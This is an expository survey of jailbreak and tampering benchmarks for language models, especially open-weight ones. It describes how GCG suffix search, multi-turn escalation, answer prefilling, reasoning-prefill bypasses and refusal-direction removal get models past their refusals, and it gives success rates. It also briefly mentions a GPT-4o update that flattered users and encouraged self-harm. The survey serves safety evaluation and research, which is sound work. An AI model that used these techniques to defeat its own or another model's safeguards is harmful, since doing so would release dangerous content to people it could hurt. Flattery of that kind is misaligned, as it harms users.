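# Adversarial robustness benchmarks for language models and the threat to open-weight models

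## What a robustness benchmark measures and what access to the weights adds

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, which gives it useful knowledge and some dangerous knowledge. They then train it further, on example answers written by people and on human ratings of its output, so that it acts as an assistant and declines harmful requests, such as for help building a weapon. The part of this later training meant to prevent harm is called safety training, and an answer that declines a request is called a refusal. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that attackers can target this later training to recover the capabilities it was meant to curb. The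 best-known method is the jailbreak, a text input worded so that the model answers a request it would otherwise refuse.

An adversarial robustness benchmark measures how well a model's refusals hold up against attack. The tester takes a set of harmful requests, applies one or more attacks, and counts how often the model gives a harmful answer. The result is usually a single number per model, which depends heavily on what the tester allows the attacker to do. Most standard benchmarks allow only text. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that HarmBench, one of the most widely used, covers only prompt-based attacks. This limit is sensible when people can reach a model only through a company's website, but it is a poor one for a model that anyone can download.

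### Hosted, open-weight and open-source models

The owner of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users reach the model through a chat page or an API, an interface that lets other programs send it text. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. Many people call such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, reserve that term for fuller releases, since most developers publish the weights but not the training data or training pipeline. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a still stricter definition for AI. It requires the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, all under terms that let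 anyone use, study, modify and share the system.

For robustness the weights are what count. Somebody who has them can run, inspect and retrain the model without ever seeing the original data.

### Threat models and levels of access

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and budget. The goal might be a usable answer to one particular harmful request, or any harmful output at all. Access covers the parts of the system the attacker can use or change. Knowledge includes whether the attacker knows which defences the developer has used and can design around them. The budget may limit attempts, training steps, computing time, money or skill. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) warned that small differences in these assumptions can produce large differences in measured robustness, and that a defence tested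 under a narrow threat model is likely to fail under a looser one.

Access to a language model comes in roughly five levels, and a person who holds the weights has all of them.

1. Text input. The attacker sends messages and reads the replies. Jailbreaks that people write by hand need nothing more, nor do automated searches that learn only from the replies.
2. Control of the answer's opening and of sampling. Whoever runs the model decides what text it continues from, and so can write the first words of its answer (prefilling). They also choose how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities, and can draw as many answers as they like and keep the worst.
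3. Gradients. A gradient shows how a small change in each number fed to the model would shift its output. With gradients the attacker no longer has to search blindly. The search can run over text, or over the numerical vectors that represent text inside the model, which need not correspond to any words (an embedding attack).
4. Activations. These are the intermediate numbers that the model computes between input and output. An attacker can alter them while the model runs, for example to suppress the internal direction associated with refusing.
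5. Weights. The attacker can edit the weights directly or train the model further, and the change is permanent.

Changing the activations or the weights, as opposed to the input, is tampering.

Authors usually describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but they define these terms differently. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out which access each technique needs and put fine-tuning (further training on new data) beyond the grey-box level. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists fine-tuning on custom data under grey-box access. NIST instead classifies attacks by what the attacker knows, and its white-box attacker also knows the training data. By that standard, someone who has downloaded a typical open-weight model is only a grey-box attacker, even though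 they can modify the model however they like. The terms "API access" and "full access" are clearer. API access means sending inputs to a hosted model and reading the outputs. Full access means being able to read and change the weights and activations and to control how the model generates text.

The access needed to find an attack can also differ from the access needed to use it. An attacker can compute a jailbreak with the gradients of an open model and then type it into a hosted one. Schwinn and colleagues cite earlier work in which text computed on models of about 7 billion parameters also worked against the largest proprietary models. Such an attack still counts as prompt-based because the target receives only text.

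### Two attackers who are easy to confuse

Open-weight models also run as hosted services, so "an attack on an open-weight model" can describe two different situations. For example, a company can run gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for download in August 2025, behind its own chat page. Its customers can only send text, and the company can screen requests and answers, keep logs and close accounts. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that in some settings companies will have to build such safeguards themselves to match the protection around OpenAI's own products. OpenAI calls the document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because it describes only the model, and others will build the systems around it.

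The other attacker downloads the weights and does not need unusual hardware to run them. According to OpenAI, the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, runs on machines with as little as 16 GB of memory, and the larger fits on a single 80 GB graphics processor.

Prompt-based benchmarks test a model through the kind of access a customer has. But testers often run the model without the filters a company would add, so the score may overstate the harm that customers can get out of the service. The same score can badly understate what someone who has downloaded the weights can do.

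No provider oversees how someone with the weights uses the model. CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that Anthropic recently found users misusing its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic could ban and report their accounts because the models run on a system it oversees. A developer whose model runs on a stranger's computer cannot see how it is used and has no account to ban. Filters released with the weights do not help much either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes them as trivial for anyone with the model to switch off.

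The developer of an open-weight model also cannot withdraw it after release. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update of GPT-4o, a hosted model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned to the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues report is downloaded more than 3 million times a month. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the 2025 International AI Safety Report as saying that nobody can roll back all existing copies of a published model. A developer can publish a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues observe that this works only where downstream users choose to adopt it, and an attacker has reason to keep the old one.

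The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, but adds that many users will lack the skill or the incentive. Tse and colleagues note that running and retraining the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. These are fair reasons not to treat every download as a worst case, but they are weaker than they seem, because only one person has to remove the safeguards and can then share the modified copy. The model-sharing site Hugging Face already lists thousands of models advertised as having their refusals removed.

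### The quantity a benchmark estimates

What a careful tester wants to know is how much harm the most effective affordable attack can get out of the model. As a formula:

worst-case harm of M = max H(a(M)), over all attacks a in A with cost(a) ≤ B and U(a(M)) ≥ (1 − ε) × U(M)

M is the model, a is an attack, and a(M) is the model under that attack, which may be the original model given a hostile prompt or an altered copy of it. H is the measured harm, for instance the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. A is the set of attacks the tester permits, and B is the limit on the attacker's resources. U is utility, the model's general ability as measured by an ordinary test, and ε is the largest fraction of utility that an attack can destroy and still count.

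Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions in a general exam correctly. The tester sets B at 10 hours of computing time and ε at 0.1, so an attacked model must still score at least 54%. These are the candidates, with invented figures:

| Attack | Cost (hours) | Exam score under attack | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically reworded requests | 5 | 60% | 0.15 |
| Writing the opening of the answer | 1 | 60% | 0.50 |
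| Light further training | 4 | 57% | 0.80 |
| Heavy further training | 8 | 41% | 0.90 |
| Very long search over training settings | 300 | 58% | 0.95 |

Heavy training is excluded because it ruins the model, and the long search because it costs too much. If A contains only text attacks, the worst-case harm is 0.15. It rises to 0.50 if A also includes control of the answer's opening, and to 0.80 if training is added as well. All three figures are correct for the same model, but they cover different sets of attacks. A developer who publishes only the first figure with a downloadable model has given customers the figure they need but omitted the one that applies to people who download the weights.

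Real evaluations go wrong in this way. Some defences aim to stop attackers from retraining an open-weight model, and their designers tested them mainly against retraining. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) objects that this assumes the model has to learn the harmful behaviour, when it may already have the knowledge. Prefilling and refusal-direction removal (editing out the internal direction linked to refusing) only have to elicit that knowledge. Both attacks fall within the same threat model and work without gradients, and an attacker would probably try them first. Schwinn and colleagues found a similar gap in a mathematically guaranteed defence against text attacks. The defence had a second model check every stretch of the input for a harmful instruction, and the guarantee applied only if the input contained one. An attacker who could also change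 the instruction got past the defence.

*TamperBench* comes closest to applying the formula in practice. Hossain and colleagues assume full access and run nine tampering attacks, with 40 search trials per attack on each model, or up to 360 trials per model. They keep the highest harm score among the trials in which the model loses no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. When they relaxed that limit to 20%, measured harm rose further, with marked jumps for two small Qwen3 models. With no limit, some models received very high harm scores but had lost much of the ability that would make their answers useful. Hossain and colleagues concede that an attack can succeed without preserving general ability, and the right ε does seem to depend on the harm, since writing abusive messages takes far less ability than writing working malware.

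Any such figure is a lower bound, because a tester can try only some of the attacks in A. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, note that even the possible strings of 20 tokens vastly outnumber the particles in the known universe. A high score therefore shows that someone can get harmful output, but a low score shows only that the attacks tried, at the budget used, did not produce it. To learn about text attacks that nobody has found yet, Che and colleagues propose tampering tests even for models that will stay hosted. They take the idea from engineering, where designers test a building against loads well beyond those they expect it to bear.

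### The parts of a benchmark

The tester has to build or choose something for each term in the formula. The prompts are the harmful requests over which H is averaged, and the attacks make up A. The search is the procedure for choosing each attack's settings, and it determines how much of the budget B the tester uses. A training attack that fails when run once with default settings may succeed when tuned. The judge is the person, model or classifier that produces H by deciding whether each output is harmful. The utility check supplies U and enforces ε. In the report, the tester chooses which figures to publish and what detail to give about access and budget.

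A weakness in any part of the benchmark changes the final score. A short search makes a model look safer than it is, while a judge that counts vague or useless answers as harmful makes it look less safe. The score also depends on how the results are summarized. Hossain and colleagues report both the maximum over all attacks and the average over the malicious ones, because the average gives some idea of how much searching an attacker would need to do.

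Attack budgets are harder to compare because, as Casper and colleagues find, testers measure them in tokens, training steps, computing power or effort. They also point out that an attacker may get through thousands of training steps in minutes, for tens of dollars, so a model's resistance to that many steps can sound stronger than it is.

Many developers do not publish results from tampering tests. Che and colleagues note that, according to Meta's published accounts, its safety testing before the release of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight release, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported results from adversarial fine-tuning done before release.

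## How the standard jailbreak benchmarks are built

The best-known jailbreak benchmarks date from 2023 and 2024. Most of the models they first tested are obsolete, but researchers still use their prompts and judges. Newer benchmarks have also kept their main restriction, which is that the attack must be input that a user could send to a chat service. Several benchmarks let the attacker study the weights while searching for that input, but none of the benchmarks described below lets the attacker change the weights or write the opening of the model's answer.

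### AdvBench and the GCG attack

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench to measure the attack it proposed. AdvBench contains 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful instructions. An attack succeeds on a string only if the model outputs it exactly, and on an instruction if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply, which a human sometimes has to judge. The main targets were Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, two open-weight chat models with about 7 billion parameters each.

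The attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a short run of tokens, called the suffix, after an unchanged harmful request. An automated search picks tokens that make the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing to the request and restating it. The idea is that a model that has begun to comply will usually continue. Zou and colleagues target the opening rather than a complete answer because one request has many possible harmful answers, and because they wanted a suffix that would work for many requests.

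The search needs a number to minimise. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far, and the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Let x be the whole input, including the suffix, and let y be the target opening, made up of the tokens y₁ to y_H. The loss is

L(x) = −log p(y | x) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_H₋₁)]

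A lower loss means the compliant opening is more probable. The loss is about 9.2 when the model assigns that opening a probability of 1 in 10,000, and about 0.7 when the probability is one half.

Minimising this is awkward because tokens are discrete. The search cannot shade gradually from one word into another, and trying every token in the vocabulary at every position would take far too long. GCG uses the gradient to narrow the choice, and each round has three steps:

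1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the token at each position in the suffix. This gives a rough estimate of which replacements would lower the loss.
2. Draw a random sample from the most promising replacements, across all positions.
3. Run the model on each candidate to get its exact loss, and keep the best one.

An older method, AutoPrompt, worked in almost the same way but considered only one position per round. It got Llama-2-7B-Chat to output 3% of the exact harmful strings that Zou and colleagues tried, compared with 57% for GCG. GCG can also add up the losses for several requests and several models to find one suffix that works on all of them. A single suffix computed on 25 instructions got Llama-2-7B-Chat to comply with 84% of 100 instructions not used in the search.

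The first step of each round requires the weights, since software calculates the gradient by working backwards through the model. But the resulting suffix is text, and Zou and colleagues assume throughout that the attacker controls only the user's message, so they leave the developer's instructions and the chat format unchanged. They could therefore compute suffixes on open models and send them to hosted ones. When they counted a success if any of several suffixes worked, GPT-3.5 complied with 86.6% of 388 test instructions, GPT-4 with 46.9% and Claude 2 with 2.1%.

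GCG is a roundabout way to attack a model that the attacker runs on their own machine. It uses all of its computation to make a compliant opening to the response more probable, but the attacker can write that opening themselves.

### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

Other automated attacks followed quickly, and each paper tended to test its attack differently. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier work. They also found that the maximum length of the model's answer, which nobody had standardised, could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. Comparing success rates from different papers was therefore close to meaningless.

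HarmBench standardises the test procedure, including the answer length. It has 510 harmful behaviours, of which 400 are text only and 110 also involve an image. The categories include cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation, harassment and copyright violation. A hundred of the text behaviours are contextual, meaning they come with background material that makes the request more specific. Mazeika and colleagues added these because much of the information requested in earlier lists was easy to find. One of them spent ten minutes on each of 20 randomly chosen AdvBench behaviours and could satisfy half of them using Google, but could satisfy none in a matching sample of HarmBench's contextual behaviours.

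The first round of tests ran 18 attack methods against 33 models, 24 of them open and 9 closed. The attacks included the unmodified request, jailbreaks written by people, GCG, and PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. For most behaviours, the judge is a version of Llama 2 13B that Mazeika and colleagues trained to classify answers. For copyright, a separate program checks whether the protected text appears. The judge counts an answer as harmful if it is a clear attempt to do what the request asked, even a faulty one, so malware that would not run still counts. This separates compliance from ability, which is reasonable for a test of refusals, but the score does not indicate how dangerous the answers are.

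No attack worked well on every model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Robustness varied widely between model families but not with size within a family, at least from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Mazeika and colleagues also used the benchmark to build a defence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a pool of GCG attacks that they updated throughout training. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against this model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. The gain was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, so even among text attacks, resistance to one method carried over only partly to others.

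*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is smaller and puts more weight on reproducibility. It contains 100 harmful behaviours, 55 of them new and the rest from AdvBench, HarmBench and a related competition. It pairs each with a harmless request on the same topic, to catch models that refuse too much. The benchmark began with four attacks and four models (Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), and it keeps a public archive of the attack strings and the answers they produced. Chao and colleagues chose Llama-3-70B as the judge partly because its weights are public, so no company can alter it between tests.

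Chao and colleagues formally define a jailbreak as a prompt, which can be any sequence of tokens, that makes a model produce output a judge marks as meeting a given harmful goal. Their benchmark accepts submissions from attackers with any level of access to the model, including full access, but each submission must be a prompt. In their limitations section, they write that they had to restrict what attackers may do, and that they do not allow changes to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or prefilling.

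Even within this limit, the measured robustness of Llama-2-7B depended heavily on the choice of attack. A popular handwritten jailbreak and PAIR each succeeded on 0% of the behaviours, and GCG succeeded on 3%. The fourth attack, which combines a handwritten template with a random search over a suffix, succeeded on 90%.

GCG's success rate against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model varies just as much with the benchmark. With a separate suffix for each behaviour, it was 56% on AdvBench, 31.8% on HarmBench and 3% on JailbreakBench. Chao and colleagues attribute the 3% figure mainly to harder behaviours and a stricter judge.

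### What the older benchmarks are used for now

Researchers now often use these benchmarks as raw material for new ones. For *TeleAI-Safety*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a set of 342 harmful requests by pooling AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and one other collection. They then discarded duplicates, requests with confusing role-play, and requests that well-aligned models did not already refuse consistently. They also compare 19 judges, including HarmBench's. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still describes HarmBench as especially valuable for repeated rounds of safety training. Old target models also remain in use. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tests several models, including Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023.

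When benchmarks reuse public prompts, developers can train on them, deliberately or not, and a good score may then reflect familiarity with the test. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of the most widely used jailbreak benchmarks, which publish both their prompts and their judges, in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. HarmBench forbids tuning on its test set but relies on developers to comply.

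StrongREJECT, also from 2024, has been influential mainly for its scoring. According to Maple and colleagues, it argues that a yes-or-no success rate overstates how well an attack works when the model doesn't refuse but gives an answer of little use to a wrongdoer. StrongREJECT therefore grades whether the model refused and how specific and convincing the answer is, and combines these into a score from 0 to 1. Since the score depends only on the request and the answer, testers can use it for any attack, including one that alters the weights.

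### TeleAI-Safety and the MLCommons benchmarks

TeleAI-Safety, from China Telecom's AI institute, is among the broadest recent suites. Chen and colleagues ran 15 attacks on nine closed models and 19 on five open ones. The four additional attacks include GCG, which requires a model's gradients to run directly on it. They call the open models "white-box" and describe their parameters and internal states as fully accessible, but they too formally define a jailbreak as a search for a prompt.

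Across the 15 attacks tried on both groups, the mean success rate, calculated from the published tables, was about 40% for open models and 32% for closed ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to content filters around the closed models, which stopped some attacks before the model could answer. If they are right, the comparison is partly between models on their own and products that include filters.

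The averages also rank Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (31%) as more robust than GPT-4.1 (36%) or Gemini 2.5 Pro (38%). This ranking does not account for the fact that outsiders can retrain the Llama model but not the other two.

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that maintains AI benchmarks, bases its approach to robustness on ordinary safety testing. Its AILuminate safety benchmark sends a chat system more than 24,000 prompts per language, one at a time and without attacks, across 12 categories of hazard. A group of safety models judges the answers, and the system receives an overall grade and a grade for each hazard. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts private, which makes it harder to train on the test.

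The jailbreak benchmark adds a second measurement to this one. Its testers first send each harmful request unmodified, then send it again inside a jailbreak, and compare the two results. The outcome is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe answers without attack − share of safe answers under attack

Version 1.0 starts from 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards, and applies 12 jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues left one jailbreak out of the figures because of a problem with the judge. All eight models tested are open-weight. The share of safe answers fell from 88.92% to 81.35% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer had a mean gap of about 21 points. If each model counts equally, the other five must have had a mean gap of roughly zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it.

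Maple and colleagues give several reasons why a negative gap may not be as good a result as it appears. The judge may have erred, the model may have failed to understand the disguised request, or it may have learned to recognise the style of jailbreaks and refuse anything written that way, including harmless requests. The last possibility matters most for open weights, because a person who can retrain the model does not need to write anything that looks like a jailbreak.

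Maple and colleagues assume an attacker who sends one message and sees one reply, with no access to the weights, the system prompt or the model's internal states. They list changes to the weights among the things they do not test. However, the models' open-weight status did affect publication. Under MLCommons policy, the developer of an open-weight model can block the results only if its licence or terms of use forbid benchmarking, and none of the eight models had such a ban.

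| Benchmark | Harmful requests | Attacks | Models | Judge | Highest access tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (2023) | 500 strings, 500 instructions | GCG and three earlier searches | Two open models directly, others by transfer | Exact match, or a reasonable attempt to comply | Gradients, to find text |
| HarmBench (2024) | 510 | 18 | 24 open, 9 closed | Specially trained Llama 2 13B; text matching for copyright | Gradients, to find text or images |
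| JailbreakBench (2024) | 100, plus 100 harmless | 4 at launch, open to submissions | 2 open, 2 closed | Llama-3-70B | Gradients, to find text |
| TeleAI-Safety (2025) | 342 | 19 on open models, 15 on closed | 5 open, 9 closed | 19 judges compared | Gradients, to find text |
| AILuminate safety v1.0 | Over 24,000 prompts per language | None | General-purpose chat systems | Group of safety models | Text input |
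| MLCommons Jailbreak v1.0 (2026) | 264 | 12, of which 11 count | 8 open | Group of language models, checked against human labels | Text input, one message |

StrongREJECT is not in the table because others have used it for its scoring method, which does not depend on the attacker's access to the model.

### Why the attack has to be text

Jailbreak benchmarks are only partly built around closed APIs, though critics sometimes describe them that way. Most of the models in HarmBench are open, as are all of those in the new MLCommons benchmark, and four of the six benchmarks in the table include attacks that require a set of weights to compute. But the attacks still take the form they would against a closed API, since each has to be something that a person could type into a chat (or, in HarmBench's image tests, upload).

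In the jailbreak literature, a "white-box attack" generally means one that uses the model's internals to write a better prompt. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* defines it as full access to parameters and architecture, which "enables gradient-based optimization of adversarial prompts". *SoK* (2026), a review of research on jailbreak robustness, likewise gives its white-box attacker the parameters, gradients and architecture, but rules out fine-tuning and prefilling. A "white-box" result therefore usually covers only prompt optimization, which often takes a lot of compute, though a reader could easily assume that the testers had tried everything an owner of the weights can do.

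There are good reasons to restrict the benchmarks to text attacks, and comparability is probably the most important. Any chat model accepts text, so a tester can run the same attack on GPT-4 and Llama-2 and list the results in one table. A column for fine-tuning attacks would be blank for many closed models and, where a company does offer fine-tuning as a service, would measure something different. Chao and colleagues can also archive an attack string for anyone to replay later, whereas archiving a fine-tuned model means storing and distributing a large file that will answer harmful requests.

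*SoK* gives a more principled reason for its exclusions, which are meant to limit the evaluation to jailbreaks that come from the model's own behaviour rather than outside manipulation. This distinction is sensible for a researcher studying why models misread certain prompts, but it is hard to apply consistently. A model that continues from a prefilled opening is also showing its own behaviour, and a suffix optimised against the model's gradients is clearly outside manipulation. Attackers, moreover, have no reason to limit themselves to one kind of jailbreak.

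Another reason to test only text attacks is that they are realistic for hosted services. Maple and colleagues set out to test models "deployed as text-based, user-facing inference services", and a customer of such a service can do little except send text. This reason no longer applies once the attacker has a copy of the model.

A text benchmark can also run entirely through cloud services, and Chao and colleagues advertise that testers need no graphics processors of their own to use theirs. But this advantage applies only to the simpler text attacks. Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG takes 20 minutes to produce a single test case for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Producing one test case for each of HarmBench's 400 text behaviours would take about 133 hours. Casper and colleagues point out that a fine-tuning attack can take only minutes. A thorough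 search over its settings takes longer, but a benchmark with enough computing power to run GCG can also run at least a few tampering attacks.

### Cisco's study of eight open-weight models

In the Cisco study *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested open-weight models from eight developers in the United States, Europe and China. They treated the models as black boxes, examining them only from the outside, although they may have had the weights for some of them on their own machines, since they describe using both APIs and "local inference setups".

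In the single-turn part, each model received 1,024 prompts drawn at random from a private database. The multi-turn part used 96 harmful goals and five conversational strategies, such as starting with innocent questions and escalating, or splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, wrote the attack messages, adapting each one to the target's last reply, and also judged whether the attack had achieved its goal. Conversations typically lasted 5 to 10 turns.

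| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct (Meta) | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Zhipu AI) | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT (Google) | 15.33% | 25.86% |

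On average, the success rate rose from about 13% to about 64%. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as between twofold and tenfold, but their own figures range from 1.7 times (Gemma) to 8.5 times (Phi-4). The rate still rose for every model, and benchmarks that allow only one message don't measure this increase. AdvBench-style testing, for example, would have made Qwen3-32B look fairly safe.

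It is harder to say how much of the increase comes from conversation itself. The two parts of the study used different sets of harmful requests, whereas the MLCommons benchmark compares the same request under two conditions. A multi-turn attacker also gets several tries, while a single-turn attacker gets one. The number of conversations is unclear too. Chang and colleagues give 499 "across all models", but 96 goals with five strategies each would come to 480 for a single model.

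Chang and colleagues attribute the ranking to the developers' priorities. They suggest that Google and OpenAI put more work into safety training, while Meta, Mistral and Alibaba left more of it to the companies that deploy their models. That is plausible, but the study has no way to test it. Gemma-3-1B-IT is also by far the smallest of the eight models, so it may be worse at following a long, manipulative conversation well enough to produce the harmful output. Chang and colleagues list comparisons between different sizes of the same model as future work.

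Cisco sells AI security products, and the study is in part an advertisement for them. Chang and colleagues ran the tests with a Cisco product, AI Validation, and they state in a disclaimer that the findings are meant to highlight risks and "the value of professional AI security solutions". This commercial interest is a reason to want independent replication, though it does not make the numbers wrong. Replication is difficult because the prompt database is private.

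The commercial angle also shows in the advice, nearly all of which is for companies that run a model for others. Chang and colleagues recommend that these companies write stricter system prompts, filter inputs and outputs with third-party tools, limit the rate of requests, and keep logs. They also urge developers to take steps against users who fine-tune the safeguards away, but they did not fine-tune any of the eight models to see how easily this can be done.

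## Attacks that need the model in hand but leave its weights unchanged

Someone who has downloaded a model can get past its refusals without changing its weights. They can write the start of its answer, feed it input vectors that don't correspond to any text, or alter its activations while it runs.

### Why the first words of an answer matter

A chat model receives a conversation as one long run of tokens, with a marker after the user's message that opens the assistant's turn. On a chat website, the model always generates the first word of its answer. Someone who runs the model themselves can add words after the marker, and the model continues from them as if it had generated them.

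For any one compliant opening, the chance that the model both produces it and goes on to give a harmful answer is

p(opening, then harmful answer | request) = p(opening | request) × p(harmful answer | request, opening)

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting with that opening, and a 90% chance of continuing harmfully once it has (both figures are invented). A plain request then gets a harmful answer by this route less than once in 1,000 tries. If the attacker writes the opening, the chance is 90%. GCG instead has to search for text that makes the model more likely to produce the opening itself.

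The two factors can differ so much because of how developers train models to refuse. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) explains that safety training often teaches a model to give refusal words a high probability immediately after a harmful request. A prefilled opening that implies consent makes those words less likely. The paper cites *Safety alignment should be made more than just a few tokens deep* (Qi et al., 2025) for the point that prefilling works particularly well on models whose safety training is shallow in this sense.

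### Prefilling across 50 models

Vega and colleagues showed in 2023 that simple prefills worked on early open-weight models, but most later studies covered only a few models and a few kinds of opening. Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, tested 50 models from six developers: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot AI, OpenAI and Z.ai. They used 23 styles of opening that do not depend on the model under attack, with five variants of each for every request. A freely available copy of Google's Gemma 3 27B with its refusals removed wrote most of the openings, so an attacker would not need to be good at writing them.

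The main test set, ClearHarm, has 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Struppek and colleagues sent each request 115 times with prefilling (23 strategies with five variants each) and 115 times without it. This controls for the number of tries, which Cisco's study did not do. Two guard models, trained to recognise harmful content, judged each answer without seeing the prefilled opening. An attack counted as a success only if both rated the answer clearly harmful.

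Even without prefilling, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused far more reliably. With prefilling, these differences mostly disappeared. The best single strategy succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next. When a request counted as a success if any of the 23 strategies worked, every model came close to 100% except the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, at 75%. Larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones in the same family.

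The figures near 100% may be too high, because each request gets 115 attempts and a judge could wrongly pass any of them. If the judges wrongly passed 1% of harmless answers, and the errors were independent, about 68% of requests would count as successes even if every answer were harmless. Some models score low without prefilling, which suggests that the real error rate on plain refusals is much lower than 1%, but half-compliant answers are harder to judge. The rate for the best single strategy is safer to quote because it allows only five attempts per request. Struppek and colleagues checked answers by hand and found a few errors in each direction, but did not think these affected the overall trends.

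Success depended heavily on the choice of opening. Across six recent models, generic agreement that did not mention the topic succeeded on an average of 19.6% of requests. Agreement that named the request reached 47.1%, and the three best strategies averaged between 67% and 74%. Openings with scrambled or broken-up text did badly. The claim that the first few words determine whether a model refuses is therefore only partly true of recent models, which can often still refuse after a bare "yes". A benchmark that tests prefilling with a single generic opening could also report a model as fairly robust when it is not.

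### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before its final answer, so an attacker can prefill either part. Struppek and colleagues mainly prefilled the reasoning. When their attacks succeeded on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, the model typically put almost all the harmful content in its reasoning, and often then refused in its final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successes because the reasoning usually contained well-organised instructions or code. That seems right for an open-weight model, since anyone who runs it can read the reasoning. A judge that saw only the final answer would have recorded many of these cases as refusals.

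The gpt-oss models behaved differently. When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, all the strategies together succeeded on 25% of requests. When they bypassed the reasoning and prefilled the final answer, the success rate was at least 99% for both gpt-oss models. A tester who tried only the first approach could wrongly conclude that OpenAI had largely solved the problem.

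Bypassing the working usually makes the model worse at mathematics, though. gpt-oss-120b normally scores 96.2% on the MATH-500 problem set, and nearly all the strategies lowered this by between 10 and 54 percentage points. Most of these attacks would not count under TamperBench's 10% utility constraint. Struppek and colleagues then wrote an opening modelled on the way gpt-oss usually begins its working, with little refinement. This succeeded on 92.2% of requests, produced longer harmful answers and lowered the MATH-500 score by only 4.8 points, well within the constraint. On the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, the best general strategy succeeded on about 32% of requests, and a similarly tailored opening raised this to 54.8%. Cutting the working short after that opening raised it to 83.8%.

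The constraint may also be too strict here. Struppek and colleagues note that many harmful requests require factual knowledge more than reasoning, so an attacker may not mind if the model becomes bad at mathematics. But their test requests were mostly general questions of this kind. They did not test highly technical requests, where the loss of reasoning would matter more, or check whether the harmful answers were factually correct.

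Struppek and colleagues also compared prefilling with refusal-direction removal, which edits the weights. The edited models complied with 78.2% of requests for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, 91.6% for the Instruct version and 98.3% for gpt-oss-120b. They describe these rates as roughly equal to those of prefilling with all strategies available, but the edited models had five runs per request and the prefilled models had 115. GPT-5.2 judged the quality of the answers, and preferred those from prefilling in 86.9% of comparisons for gpt-oss-120b but those from the edited model in at least 85% for the two Qwen models. Neither attack is always stronger, so a tester would have to run both to find out which is worse for a given model.

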